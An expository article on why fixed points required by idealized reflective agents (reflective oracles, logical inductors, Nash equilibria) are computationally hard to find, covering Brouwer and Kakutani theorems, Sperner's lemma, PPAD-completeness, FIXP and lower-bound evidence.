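# The computational cost of the fixed points that idealized reflective agents require

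## What fixed points do idealized reflective agents need, and why?

An idealized reflective agent is a mathematical model of a reasoner that predicts a world containing itself and, usually, others like it. Game theorists, philosophers and computer scientists use such models to study what perfect reasoning would look like in that situation. The agents' actions depend on their predictions, but the correct predictions depend on their actions. To be correct, a set of predictions x must therefore be a fixed point of a function f, meaning that f(x) = x, where f(x) is what would happen if every agent acted on x. Classical theorems guarantee that such points exist under broad conditions, but they don't provide a quick way to find one, and there is good evidence that in general no quick way exists.

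### Matching pennies between two programs

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins it if they differ. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) considers this game when the players are two computer programs with unlimited computing power and access to each other's source code.

If the first program simulates the second to copy its choice, and the second simulates the first to choose the opposite, neither ever moves. Each simulation contains another, without end, so faster hardware does not help. Nor does a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether any ordinary program will eventually stop. A program with such a device can predict ordinary programs, but in general it cannot predict another program that also has the device. The economist Ken Binmore, whom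 Fallenstein and colleagues quote, concluded in 1987 that a universal machine can predict its opponents perfectly, but not while it is also playing against them.

One repair, described in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), is to have each program skip the simulation with some small probability ε and play a default move instead. With two such programs, the chain of simulations ends with probability 1, after 1/ε runs on average. With three players, each run starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, so for small ε the number of runs can grow without limit. Even with two players, the simulation gives only one sample of what the opponent might do, which is not necessarily a correct prediction.

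There is a second problem besides the regress. Suppose both programs are given a forecast of the two moves, so neither has to compute it. If the programs are deterministic, there are four possible forecasts, and acting on any of them makes it false. Given heads–heads, the second player switches to tails. Given heads–tails, the first player switches to tails. Given tails–tails, the second switches to heads, and given tails–heads, the first switches to heads, which restores the original forecast. The map from forecasts to best replies cycles through the four pairs and has no fixed point. More computing power would not help, because no correct deterministic forecast exists.

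### The liar machine

Fallenstein and colleagues strip the paradox down to a single program. They add an oracle, here a device that any program can query about the probable output of any other program, including programs that query the same device. A query names a program M and a threshold p. The oracle must answer 1 if M outputs 1 with probability above p, and 0 if the probability is below p. If the probability is exactly p, both answers count as correct and the oracle may pick one at random. The liar machine queries the oracle about itself, with threshold 1/2, and outputs the opposite of the answer:

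M = 1 − O(M, 1/2).

M outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer, so the oracle is wrong if it always answers 1 or always answers 0. If it instead answers 1 with probability q, M outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. When q is below 1/2, M's probability of outputting 1 is above the threshold of 1/2, so the oracle must always answer 1, which contradicts q being below 1/2. When q is above 1/2, the oracle must always answer 0, which is also a contradiction. The only consistent value is q = 1/2, because M then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the oracle may answer randomly at the threshold.

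The oracle must answer 1 with exactly the right probability, q. If q = 0.49, the machine outputs 1 with probability 0.51, and the oracle is then no longer allowed to answer 1 with probability 0.49. The required probability depends on the liar's threshold. For a threshold of 0.8, the oracle must answer 1 with probability 0.2, so that the machine outputs 1 with probability 0.8.

### Having one's source code is cheap

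The liar machine refers to itself, but this self-reference is not the source of the computational cost. In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved what is now called the second recursion theorem. It states that for any computable rule f that accepts a program text and an input, there is a program e that does exactly what f(e, x) prescribes on every input x. A programmer can therefore write any program as if its own source code were already available, and a mechanical procedure turns the draft into a program that works. The theorem extends to groups of programs that use one another's code.

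In *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem*, Imamura (2026) measures the program size and running time that one such fixed point requires. Two servers must each check a fingerprint of the other's code before they exchange confidential data. Pasting A's fingerprint into B changes B, which changes the fingerprint that A must hold, which changes A, and so on. Imamura avoids this by giving both programs the same block of data describing the pair, plus a short routine that rebuilds either program's full text from the block. Quines, programs that print their own source code, use the same trick. A template of 0.9 kilobytes produced two programs of 3.4 kilobytes each, and rebuilding and hashing the partner's source took less than a tenth of a second. Work on games between programs tends to assume this kind of access. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust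 Program Equilibria* (2022) assumes that each program has its own source code, and remarks that quines would give the same results without the assumption.

Having its own source code doesn't give a program a prediction of its own behaviour. Kleene's theorem guarantees that some program e satisfies the rule "run e, and output the opposite of whatever e outputs". That program runs forever, since no output is its own opposite, which is the same endless simulation that arises in matching pennies. Kleene's fixed points take almost no computation to find because the theorem doesn't guarantee that the program will ever finish. The fixed points that take a lot of computation are predictions that remain true after agents have acted on them.

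### The theorems of Brouwer and Kakutani

Allowing the answer to be a probability resolved the liar machine's contradiction. Two theorems from topology explain why this works in general. By Brouwer's theorem, proved around 1910, a continuous function f from a set S to itself has a fixed point if S is a nonempty, compact and convex subset of n-dimensional space. Compact here means closed and bounded, and convex means that S contains the line segment between any two of its points. The proof is short when S is the interval from 0 to 1. The difference f(x) − x is at least zero at 0 and at most zero at 1, so by continuity it equals zero somewhere on the interval, and there f(x) = x.

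Each condition blocks a way of escape:

- On the whole number line, which is unbounded, x + 1 moves every point.
- On the interval without its endpoints, which is not closed, (x + 1)/2 pushes every point towards a 1 that is missing.
- A quarter-turn moves every point of a circle. It leaves only the centre in place, and the circle, not being convex, does not contain its centre.
- A discontinuous function can jump over the fixed point, as the liar does when the oracle has to answer plainly yes or no.

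Matching pennies is like the quarter-turn of a square. The four deterministic forecasts are the corners, and the players' best replies to each forecast give the next corner. Probabilistic forecasts make up the rest of the square. The centre, which the quarter-turn leaves fixed, is the forecast that each player chooses heads half the time.

Brouwer's theorem still does not cover agents that choose the best available action. If the first player expects heads with probability 0.51, the best reply is heads with certainty; at 0.49 it is tails with certainty. At exactly 1/2, both actions and every mixture of them are equally good, and no rule for breaking the tie makes the reply continuous. The solution is to let the function return the whole set of best replies. A fixed point of such a set-valued function F is a point x that lies in F(x).

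Kakutani's theorem of 1941 guarantees a fixed point under the following conditions. S must be nonempty, compact and convex as before, and for every x in S the set F(x) must be a nonempty, convex subset of S. F must also have a closed graph, which means that if points xₙ converge to x, and points yₙ chosen from F(xₙ) converge to y, then y belongs to F(x). Best replies meet these conditions. A finite list of actions always has a best one, so F(x) is never empty. A mixture of two best replies is itself a best reply, so F(x) is convex. A reply that stays best along a converging sequence of forecasts is still best at the limit, so F has a closed graph.

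The liar has a fixed point because the values of F are convex sets. For the liar, F(q) is {1} when q is below 1/2, {0} when q is above 1/2, and the full interval from 0 to 1 when q = 1/2, so 1/2 is a fixed point. If the oracle could not randomize at the tie and had to answer 0 or 1 with certainty, F(1/2) would be {0, 1} and there would be no fixed point.

John Nash used Kakutani's theorem to prove that every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, which is a choice of possibly random strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. For two players with payoff tables A and B, who randomize independently according to x and y, this means that xᵀAy ≥ x′ᵀAy for every alternative x′ and xᵀBy ≥ xᵀBy′ for every alternative y′. Let F map each combination of strategies to the combinations of best replies against it. A fixed point of F is then a Nash equilibrium. Some games have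 several equilibria, but matching pennies has exactly one, in which both players choose heads half the time, because a player who favours either side gives the opponent a way to profit.

Neither theorem provides an efficient method for finding a fixed point. The proofs either derive a contradiction from assuming that none exists or obtain one in the limit of ever finer subdivisions of S. Neither argument bounds the work by an amount a real computer could do.

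### Two theories that rely on them

Reflective oracles extend the device in the liar example to every program at once. Fallenstein and colleagues used an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem to prove that a single assignment of answer probabilities can satisfy all queries together. Agents that use such an oracle to pick their best action, treating their opponents as an ordinary part of the world, play a Nash equilibrium against one another. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to players who learn about each other during an endless game. The oracle selects one commonly known fixed point of their beliefs about beliefs. The construction is limit-computable, meaning that a program's guesses converge to the right answers, but nobody can tell how close the current guess is.

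Logical inductors are reasoners that assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) treats each probability as the price of a share that pays a dollar if the statement is true, and requires that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits at limited risk. The traders' orders depend continuously on the day's prices, and the prices must be ones that those orders can't exploit, so setting them is again a fixed-point problem. The analogue of the liar paradox is a sentence asserting that its own price today is below p. A logical inductor's prices for such sentences converge to p.

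### What it means to find one quickly

Complexity theory studies how the number of steps an algorithm takes grows with the length n of its input. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if some fixed power of n bounds its steps. For n = 100, n³ is a million and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰, so polynomial time is the usual stand-in for "feasible". In matching pennies, one player's gain is the other's loss, and Roughgarden (2018) explains in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* that linear programming finds an equilibrium of any such two-player game in polynomial time. The hard cases are games in which the players' interests are neither opposed nor identical.

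The usual evidence that a problem is hard is NP-completeness. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose yes answers have a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. For example, whether a logical formula can be made true is a question in NP, and the certificate is an assignment of true and false to its variables that makes it true. A reduction from problem X to problem Y translates every instance of X into an instance of Y, and any solution to that instance back into a solution to the original, both in polynomial time, so a fast method for Y gives a fast method for X. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP reduces to it.

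Equilibria do not fit this scheme because the answer to "does this game have a Nash equilibrium?" is always yes, as Aaronson (2011) points out in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*. All the difficulty is in finding one. Goldberg (2011), in *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria*, compares this search to looking for a dead end or a fork in a maze with one entrance. There must be one, because a maze without forks is a single corridor, which has to end. One can check every spot in a maze drawn on paper, but this becomes infeasible when a small circuit encodes the walls of a grid of 2ⁿ by 2ⁿ cells. Verifying a proposed dead end is still easy. This is a total search problem, meaning that every instance has a solution and a computer can check a proposed solution quickly.

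Goldberg also gives Nimrod Megiddo's argument that such problems are unlikely to be NP-complete. If the formula question reduced to finding equilibria, the reduction would turn any unsatisfiable formula into a game with an equilibrium. Anyone shown that equilibrium could check it, translate it back, and confirm that it yields no satisfying assignment. Every unsatisfiable formula would then have a short proof of its unsatisfiability, which complexity theorists think is almost as unlikely as a fast method for all of NP. They therefore measure the difficulty of finding fixed points with a different class, PPAD, which rests on a guarantee closely related to the maze's.

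## How hard is it to find a Brouwer or Kakutani fixed point?

In the early 1990s, Christos Papadimitriou defined the complexity class PPAD using a version of the maze argument in which every corridor is one-way. Finding an approximate Brouwer fixed point is exactly as hard as finding the end of such a corridor, because each problem reduces to the other. The same is true of finding approximate Kakutani fixed points and approximate Nash equilibria.

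### The End-of-Line problem

An instance of End-of-Line consists of two circuits, S for successor and P for predecessor. Each takes a string of n bits and outputs a string of n bits. The 2ⁿ possible strings are the vertices of a graph, which has an arrow from v to w if S(v) = w and P(w) = v. An arrow out of v can only go to S(v), and an arrow into v can only come from P(v), so each vertex has at most one arrow in and one out. The graph therefore consists of separate paths, loops and isolated vertices. The string of n zeros has an arrow out but none in, so it is the start of a path. The task is to find any other vertex where a path starts or ends.

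Such a vertex always exists, because the path from the zero string can't run back into itself, which would give some vertex one incoming arrow too many, and can't go on forever in a finite graph. Checking a proposed answer takes only a few evaluations of S and P. Following the path from the zero string will find an answer, but this may take far too long. With n = 100, a path through all the vertices would take 40 trillion years to follow at a billion steps per second. An end of any other path also counts as an answer.

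PPAD is the class of search problems that reduce to End-of-Line in polynomial time. The name stands for "polynomial parity argument on a directed graph". The parity argument is that the number of path ends is always even, so one known end implies another. A problem is PPAD-hard if End-of-Line reduces to it, and PPAD-complete if it is also in PPAD. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for End-of-Line, and one reason for pessimism, according to Goldberg, is that S and P can be any circuits.

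### Sperner's lemma

Brouwer's theorem has a discrete counterpart, which Emanuel Sperner proved in 1928. Divide a triangle into small triangular cells and colour every corner of every cell red, green or blue. The top of the big triangle must be red, its left corner green and its right corner blue. A point on one of the three sides may only have one of the two colours at the ends of that side. Points in the interior may have any colour. Sperner's lemma guarantees that at least one cell has corners of all three colours. Here is a colouring with nine cells:

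```
        R
       R R
      G R B
     G G B B
```

An edge between a red and a green point counts as a door. The left side of the big triangle has one door, between the red point in the second row and the green point in the third. It leads into a cell with corners red, green and red. That cell has another door, between the first two points of the third row, which leads down into a cell whose lowest corner is the second green point of the bottom row. The next door leads right, into a cell with a red corner at the top and a green and a blue corner at the bottom. This cell has all three colours and no other door, so the walk stops there.

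The same walk works for every permitted colouring. A cell with red and green corners but no blue one has exactly two doors, a three-coloured cell has exactly one, and all other cells have none. The walker therefore never has to choose between doors, and can only stop in a three-coloured cell or leave the big triangle. The only way out is through the left side, because the right side has no green points and the bottom has no red ones. Along the left side the colour starts as red and ends as green, so it switches an odd number of times, and each switch is a door. Every walk that comes in and goes out uses two of these doors, so at least one door is left over, and a walk that enters there ends in a three-coloured cell.

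This proof is a reduction to End-of-Line, with the cells as vertices and the doors as arrows. Farina, in the MIT lecture notes *PPAD-completeness of Nash equilibria (Part I)*, makes the doors one-way by always passing through with red on the left and the other colour on the right. Every cell then has at most one way in and one way out. If the left side has several doors, Goldberg adds a strip of extra cells along it so that only one door opens to the outside. As with the maze, the search becomes difficult when the grid has 2ⁿ points along each side and a circuit computes the colour of each point on request.

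### From a three-coloured cell to an approximate fixed point

To look for a fixed point of a continuous function f from the triangle to itself, describe each point p by three non-negative coordinates (x, y, z) that sum to 1. The top corner is (1, 0, 0), the left corner (0, 1, 0) and the right corner (0, 0, 1). Colour p red if f lowers its x, green if f lowers its y, and blue if f lowers its z, using the first colour that applies. The coordinates of f(p) also sum to 1, so f must lower at least one of them unless p is a fixed point, in which case the search is over. This colouring obeys Sperner's rules. At the top corner y and z are zero and cannot fall, so the corner is red. On the left side z is zero, so no point there is blue.

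In a three-coloured cell, f lowers x at one corner, y at another and z at the third. Let δ be the width of a cell, and suppose that f is λ-Lipschitz, which means that it never stretches the distance between two points by more than a factor of λ. (Distance here is the largest difference in any coordinate.) Take any point p in the cell, and let q be the corner where f lowers x. Then

f(p)ₓ ≤ f(q)ₓ + λδ ≤ qₓ + λδ ≤ pₓ + (λ + 1)δ.

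So at p, f raises each of x, y and z by at most (λ + 1)δ. Since the three changes sum to zero, f cannot lower any coordinate by more than 2(λ + 1)δ. The point p is therefore an approximate fixed point, and we can make the error as small as we like by using a fine enough grid. Roughgarden proves Brouwer's theorem with essentially this argument, letting the width of the cells go to zero.

The grid has to be very fine, however. For λ = 2 and an error of one millionth, the triangle needs 6 million cells along each side, or 36 trillion in all. Each additional decimal place of accuracy adds only one digit to the statement of the problem but multiplies the number of cells by 100, so walking through the doors one by one is not a polynomial-time method.

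In one dimension, bisection finds an approximate fixed point quickly. If f moves the left end of an interval to the right and the right end to the left, we can test the midpoint, keep the half whose ends still move towards each other, and repeat. Twenty tests narrow the interval by a factor of about a million. Bisection is slow on a triangle. Counting the doors along a cut would identify a half that must contain a three-coloured cell, but on a fine grid the cut itself has exponentially many points.

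In d dimensions the argument needs d + 1 colours, and a door is a cell face that has a particular d of those colours. The economist Herbert Scarf turned the walk into an algorithm for computing economic equilibria in the 1960s. *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* (Yannakakis 2008) gives two conditions under which Scarf's method places the search for an approximate fixed point in PPAD. The first is that a computer can evaluate f in polynomial time. The second is that for every error ε there is a distance δ, with not too many digits, such that f maps points within δ of each other to points within ε of each other. Lipschitz functions satisfy the second condition as long as λ does not have too many digits. The method finds a point that f barely moves, which may still be far from any true fixed point.

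### From a path to a continuous function

Membership in PPAD means that approximate fixed points are no harder to find than path ends. They could still be easier, if continuous functions had some structure that let an algorithm avoid the long walk. To show that they are not, one has to turn any End-of-Line instance into a continuous function whose approximate fixed points all give away path ends. In a construction that Roughgarden describes, f(x) = x + g(x), where g(x) is the displacement at x. It helps to picture g as a current that carries a floating object along the paths of the graph. The construction goes as follows:

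1. Assign each of the 2ⁿ vertices a point in a high-dimensional cube, and each possible arrow the straight line between its two points. The number of dimensions is a fixed multiple of n. If one picks every coordinate at random as 1/4 or 3/4, then with high probability the points are far apart and two lines come close to each other only near a shared endpoint. (A polynomial-time reduction needs an explicit rule with the same effect.)
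2. Along the line of every arrow that is actually in the graph, let g point in the direction of the arrow, with a small constant length.
3. Near a vertex with one arrow in and one arrow out, let g turn gradually from the first direction to the second.
4. Near a vertex where a path starts or ends, let g shrink to zero.
5. Everywhere else, let g have the same small length and point in a default direction.

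The default direction uses extra coordinates that none of the lines use, so it is perpendicular to all of them. Between a path and its surroundings, g is a mixture of two perpendicular directions, which is never zero, so no accidental fixed points appear. f is also Lipschitz with a constant that does not grow with n. Because the zero string is an already known path end, the construction treats it separately, placing it in a corner of the cube and making g point away from that corner. The construction must also ensure that f never pushes a point outside the cube.

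A small circuit can compute f even though the graph has 2ⁿ vertices. Given x, it finds the nearby vertex or line, if any, and then evaluates S and P for at most three vertices to determine which arrows exist. It is just as easy to convert an approximate fixed point into an End-of-Line solution. In Roughgarden's example, g has a length of about a millionth, and any point that f moves by less than a trillionth lies close to an unknown path end, whose bits one can recover from the point's coordinates. A fast algorithm for approximate Brouwer fixed points would therefore give a fast algorithm for End-of-Line and every other problem in PPAD.

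The reduction also works in two dimensions, although lines in the plane cannot always avoid crossing. Goldberg describes the planar version, which Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng found. It draws each path as a thin red and yellow strip on a black background, so that the three colours meet only where a strip ends. Where two strips would cross, each turns aside and follows the other's route from there. This changes which start is connected to which end, but it doesn't move the ends. Any end is a valid solution to End-of-Line, so the reduction still works.

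### Games that compute

Nash also defined a continuous function whose fixed points are the equilibria of a game. Suppose a player chooses action j with probability xⱼ, and would gain gⱼ (possibly a negative amount) by switching to j entirely. The function replaces xⱼ by

(xⱼ + max(0, gⱼ)) / (1 + Σₖ max(0, gₖ)),

where the sum runs over all of the player's actions. It moves probability towards actions that do better than the current mixture, and it leaves all probabilities alone only if no such action exists for any player. An approximate fixed point of this function is an approximate equilibrium, so finding approximate equilibria is in PPAD.

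The converse requires a game whose equilibria give the fixed points of a given function f. Roughgarden presents a short construction due to Andrew McLennan and Rabee Tourky. Alice picks a point x in the cube and Bob picks a point z. Alice's payoff is 1 − |x − z|², so she wants to match Bob. Bob's payoff is 1 − |z − f(x)|², so he wants to match the image of Alice's point. If Bob randomizes, Alice's only best reply is the average of his choices. She therefore plays a single point x, Bob's only best reply is f(x), and in equilibrium x = z = f(x). But Alice and Bob have an action for every point in the cube, and even on a coarse grid the payoff table has exponentially many rows, so a polynomial-time reduction can't write it down.

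Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2005), in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, solved this problem with games that carry out the computation of f step by step. They start with a circuit whose gates do arithmetic on numbers between 0 and 1. One normally evaluates such a circuit from its inputs to its outputs. Connecting the outputs back to the inputs leaves no place to start, so the circuit becomes a system of equations, one for each gate. Computer scientists call this a generalized circuit. A solution gives every gate a number so that all the equations hold, and if the circuit computes f, the solution contains a fixed point of f. The liar machine corresponds to the smallest interesting example, a single gate with the equation x = 1 − x, whose solution is 1/2.

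In the game, the number at each gate is the probability that a player chooses 1 rather than 0. The payoffs have to make these probabilities satisfy each gate's equation in every equilibrium. Lecture slides published by the Fondation Hadamard (2017) show small groups of players, called game gadgets, whose payoffs do this. To add the probabilities x and y that players X and Y choose 1, the game includes two more players, W and Z, and Z chooses 1 with probability z. On average, W earns x + y for choosing 0 and z for choosing 1. Z earns a dollar for choosing the opposite of W.

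If z is less than x + y, W chooses 0, so Z chooses 1 and z = 1. This is possible only if x + y is greater than 1. If z is greater than x + y, W chooses 1, so Z chooses 0 and z = 0, which cannot be greater than x + y. In every equilibrium z is therefore x + y, or 1 if the sum is larger than 1. The payoffs of X and Y don't depend on W and Z, so the gadget uses x and y without affecting them. One can therefore connect many gadgets, including in a cycle.

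A comparison needs only one new player, who earns a for choosing 1 and b for choosing 0. This player chooses 1 if a > b and 0 if a < b. If a = b, every mixture is a best reply. A reflective oracle has the same freedom when a probability is exactly at its threshold. In the reduction, a comparison at a tie can therefore produce any value and cause errors in the calculations that use it. To limit the effect of these errors, the proof computes f at a cluster of points near x and averages the results, so that a few wrong values have little effect on the average.

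The resulting game has many players, each of whom interacts with only a few others. To reduce the number of players, the proof uses a larger version of matching pennies. Goldberg describes it for two players who each have n pairs of actions. The first player wins a large amount M if both choose from the same pair. In equilibrium, each player gives every pair a total probability of about 1/n but can divide it within the pair in any way. If the two actions in a pair have probabilities p and p′, the ratio p/(p + p′) is a number between 0 and 1, and it replaces one player of the original game. Additional payoffs, tiny compared with M, make these ratios influence one another as the gadgets require.

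The 2005 proof needed four players. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2005), in *Three-Player Games Are Hard*, reduced this to three a few weeks later, as did Chen and Deng independently. Chen, Deng and Teng (2007), in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, then proved that two-player games are PPAD-complete as well. Many people had expected these games to be easier, because they always have an equilibrium in rational numbers if the payoffs are rational, and the Lemke–Howson algorithm from the 1960s finds one exactly in a finite (though sometimes exponential) number of steps. The circuits in the two-player proof multiply only by constants, since multiplying two computed numbers would take a third player, but they can still encode an arbitrary End-of-Line instance.

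The early proofs covered only equilibria with exponentially small errors, because they wrote the bits of a vertex into the digits of a few coordinates. A companion paper by Chen, Deng and Teng, *Computing Nash Equilibria*, spreads these bits over many dimensions instead. A grid with only eight points along each side has 8ⁿ points in n dimensions, enough for an exponentially long path, and its cells are so large that moderate errors do not matter. The problem is therefore still PPAD-complete when the permitted error shrinks only as 1/nᶜ, for any fixed positive c. Unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time, no algorithm can find an ε-approximate equilibrium in time polynomial in both n and 1/ε.

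### How to give a computer a set-valued function

For Brouwer's theorem, the input is a circuit that computes f(x). In Kakutani's theorem, the value F(x) is a convex set, and it is less obvious how to write such a set down. Papadimitriou's original work on PPAD included a Kakutani problem in which F(x) was a polytope, a solid with flat sides, given as a list of its corners. This rules out most applications, because a ball has no corners and a cube in 100 dimensions has 2¹⁰⁰ of them.

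*The Computational Complexity of Multi-player Concave Games and Kakutani Fixed Points* (Papadimitriou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Zampetakis, 2022) instead uses a circuit that answers queries about F(x). The circuit can be a projection oracle or a weak separation oracle. Given x and another point z, a projection oracle returns the point of F(x) nearest to z. Given x, z and a margin δ, a weak separation oracle either confirms that z is within δ of F(x) or returns a plane through z that has F(x) on one side, up to an error of δ. These oracles are ordinary circuits, not reflective oracles. The goal is to find a point x whose distance from F(x) is at most a given α.

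Kakutani's closed-graph condition is too weak here because it doesn't limit how much F(x) can change between two neighbouring grid points. Papadimitriou and colleagues therefore require a Lipschitz condition for sets. There must be a constant L such that, if x and y are a distance r apart, every point of F(x) is within Lr of some point of F(y), and vice versa. A computer has no quick way to check that a circuit satisfies this everywhere, so the problem also accepts evidence of a violation as an answer, such as a few points at which F changes too fast. Every input then has a solution, as PPAD requires.

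PPAD-hardness is then easy to show. Any Brouwer function f can be written as a set-valued function F(x) = {f(x)}. Projecting any point onto this set gives f(x), so the circuit for f serves as the projection oracle. A fast algorithm for Kakutani's problem would therefore also solve Brouwer's quickly.

Membership in PPAD is much harder to prove. The proof replaces F with an ordinary function p, where p(x) is the point of F(x) nearest to x. A point is a fixed point of F exactly when it is a fixed point of p, so one can colour the grid according to the direction from x to p(x) and apply Sperner's lemma. This requires that p not change too quickly, which the proof must derive from the condition on F. With a weak separation oracle, the algorithm must also approximate p(x). This is difficult when F(x) is very thin, because the oracle's guarantee covers only points at least δ inside F(x), and a very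 thin set has none. Papadimitriou and colleagues therefore assume that every F(x) contains a ball of some fixed radius, and show that the remaining errors stay small enough.

The best-reply functions of reflective agents do not satisfy the Lipschitz condition as they stand. For the liar machine, the set of correct answers jumps from {1} to {0} as the oracle's probability q of answering 1 passes 1/2, so no constant L is large enough. One can smooth out such a jump by adding a small penalty. Suppose the oracle's new probability r is the one that maximizes

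r(1/2 − q) − (κ/2)(r − 1/2)²,

where κ is a small positive number. Without the penalty, the maximum is at r = 1 when q is below 1/2 and at r = 0 when q is above. With it, the maximum is at r = 1/2 + (1/2 − q)/κ, cut off at 0 and 1. If κ = 0.01, r falls steadily from 1 to 0 while q rises from 0.495 to 0.505. The condition now holds with L = 100, and the fixed point is still 1/2. In exchange, r is only an approximately best reply, although it never falls short by more than κ/8.

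Papadimitriou and colleagues similarly smooth the payoffs of concave games, in which each player chooses from a continuous range and receives a payoff that is a concave function of that choice. They show that finding approximate equilibria of these games is PPAD-complete, even when the payoffs are polynomials of a low, fixed degree. *The Computational Complexity of Variational Inequalities and Applications in Game Theory* (Kapron and Samieefar, 2024) uses the same kinds of oracle for a broader family of problems, in which one player's options may depend on the others' choices. These problems are also PPAD-complete, and again most of the work is in proving membership in PPAD.

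### Exact fixed points and the class FIXP

The results above concern approximate fixed points or two-player games. An exact fixed point can be irrational even if the function's description contains only whole numbers. For example, a variant of the liar machine queries the oracle about itself twice, again with threshold 1/2, and outputs 0 only if both answers are 1. If the oracle answers 1 with probability q, independently each time, the machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − q². As with the original liar, this probability must be exactly 1/2, so q = 1/√2 ≈ 0.707, which no computer can write out exactly as a ratio of whole numbers or a finite decimal.

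The same is true of games. In a two-player equilibrium, all the actions a player uses with positive probability must be equally good for that player. If we know which actions these are, this condition gives linear equations for the opponent's probabilities, which have rational solutions. With three players, each payoff depends on the product of two opponents' probabilities, so the equations are no longer linear. Nash gave an example of a simplified three-player poker game whose only equilibrium is irrational. Such a solution can be described as the root of a polynomial, but Goldberg notes that the polynomial's degree can be exponential in the number of actions.

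In 2007 Kousha Etessami and Yannakakis defined the class FIXP for problems of this kind. A problem is in FIXP if a polynomial-time algorithm can turn every instance into an arithmetic circuit whose fixed points are the solutions. The circuit may use addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, maximum, minimum and rational constants, and must compute a continuous function from a cube (or a similar region) to itself. Etessami and Yannakakis proved that finding an exact Nash equilibrium of a three-player game is FIXP-complete, which makes it as hard as any problem in the class.

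They also studied circuits that cannot multiply or divide computed numbers by each other and can only multiply them by constants. Such a circuit computes a piecewise-linear function, meaning the cube divides into flat-sided regions and the function is linear on each. Within a region, f(x) = x is a system of linear equations, so there is always a rational fixed point with few enough digits to write down. This restricted class, Linear-FIXP, equals PPAD. Requiring zero error therefore takes a problem beyond PPAD only if the function also contains an operation that is not piecewise linear.

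*FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (Shimizu, 2026) shows that the reciprocal 1/(1 + τx), for any fixed positive rational τ, can replace multiplication when combined with linear gates whose values are cut off at 0 and 1. For τ = 1, a single gate with the equation x = 1/(1 + x) already has an irrational solution, (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618. Reciprocals yield squares because the reciprocal of 1/x − 1/(x + 1) is x² + x, and squares yield products because (x + y)² − x² − y² = 2xy. Shimizu uses this gate to prove that finding exact equilibria is FIXP-complete in three models of automated bidding for advertisements. Several other exact problems, including one based on a well-known method for assigning people to places, are in FIXP, but researchers don't know whether they are FIXP-hard.

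A computer can't output an irrational solution, so one has to settle for something like the first k digits of a fixed point, or a point within ε of a true one. According to Yannakakis, all such problems lie in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. For equilibria of games with three or more players, they are also at least as hard as the square-root-sum problem, which is the problem of deciding whether √d₁ + … + √dₙ is at most k, for given whole numbers d₁, …, dₙ and k. Two sums of this kind can be extremely close, and as of 2008, whether the problem is in NP had been an open question since the 1970s. Yannakakis reports that estimating the probability that a player chooses a certain action in some exact equilibrium is already at least as hard as the square-root-sum problem, for any constant error bound below 1/2. A bound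 of 1/2 is trivial, because the guess 1/2 is never off by more than that.

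## How good is the evidence that no fast method exists?

Because each PPAD-complete problem reduces to the others, path ends, approximate fixed points and equilibria are either all easy to find or all hard, but nobody has proved which. A proof that they are hard would show that P ≠ NP, because a computer can check a proposed path end quickly, and if P = NP, it can also quickly find anything it can quickly check. The case for hardness therefore rests on lower bounds for restricted kinds of algorithm and on reductions from problems that cryptographers have long tried and failed to solve.

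### Why finding an equilibrium is not NP-hard

NP-hardness would be better evidence, because a fast method for finding equilibria would then solve every problem in NP, including thousands that people have worked on for decades. But finding equilibria is unlikely to be NP-hard, by Megiddo's argument that a reduction from the formula question to equilibria would give every unsatisfiable formula a short proof that it is unsatisfiable.

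A yes-or-no question is in the class coNP if every no answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Roughgarden points out that such proofs would put the formula question in coNP and, because every problem in NP reduces to that question, would make NP and coNP equal. The only facts about games that the argument uses are that a solution always exists and is easy to check, so it applies to every total search problem, including factoring whole numbers.

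PPAD-hardness is weaker evidence than NP-hardness that no fast method exists. A fast method for an NP-complete problem would also give fast methods for every problem in PPAD, but as far as anyone knows, a fast method for a PPAD-complete problem would not give one for NP-complete problems. Equilibria could therefore be easy to find even if P differs from NP.

The evidence for hardness is somewhat better for total search problems in general than for PPAD. Roughgarden presents a proof by Pavel Hubáček, Moni Naor and Eylon Yogev that some total search problem is hard on average if some problem in NP is. They start from an NP problem whose random instances are solvable about half the time, and for which no fast method can tell which instances are solvable noticeably better than guessing. They generate 2n instances by combining a random n-bit seed with each of 2n fixed strings. If the strings are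 chosen at random, the probability that a given seed produces no solvable instance is about 2⁻²ⁿ. There are only 2ⁿ seeds, so for almost any choice of strings, every seed produces at least one solvable instance, and the task "solve one of these 2n instances" always has a solution.

Anyone with a fast method for this task could hide the instance they care about at a random place among the 2n. Nothing distinguishes it from the rest, so if it is solvable, the method solves it with probability at least 1/(2n), which is enough to beat guessing. (Choosing the fixed strings by computer requires a further, fairly standard assumption.) However, a counting argument guarantees the solution here, rather than a path leading to it as in PPAD, and Roughgarden lists an analogous result for PPAD as an open problem.

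### When an algorithm can only evaluate the function

The unconditional lower bounds apply to algorithms that can evaluate f at any point they choose but can't inspect how f is computed. Michael Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Stephen Vavasis proved in 1989 that any such algorithm needs, in the worst case, a number of evaluations exponential in both the digits of accuracy and the number of dimensions. This includes Scarf's method and other general-purpose fixed-point methods that work by evaluating f.

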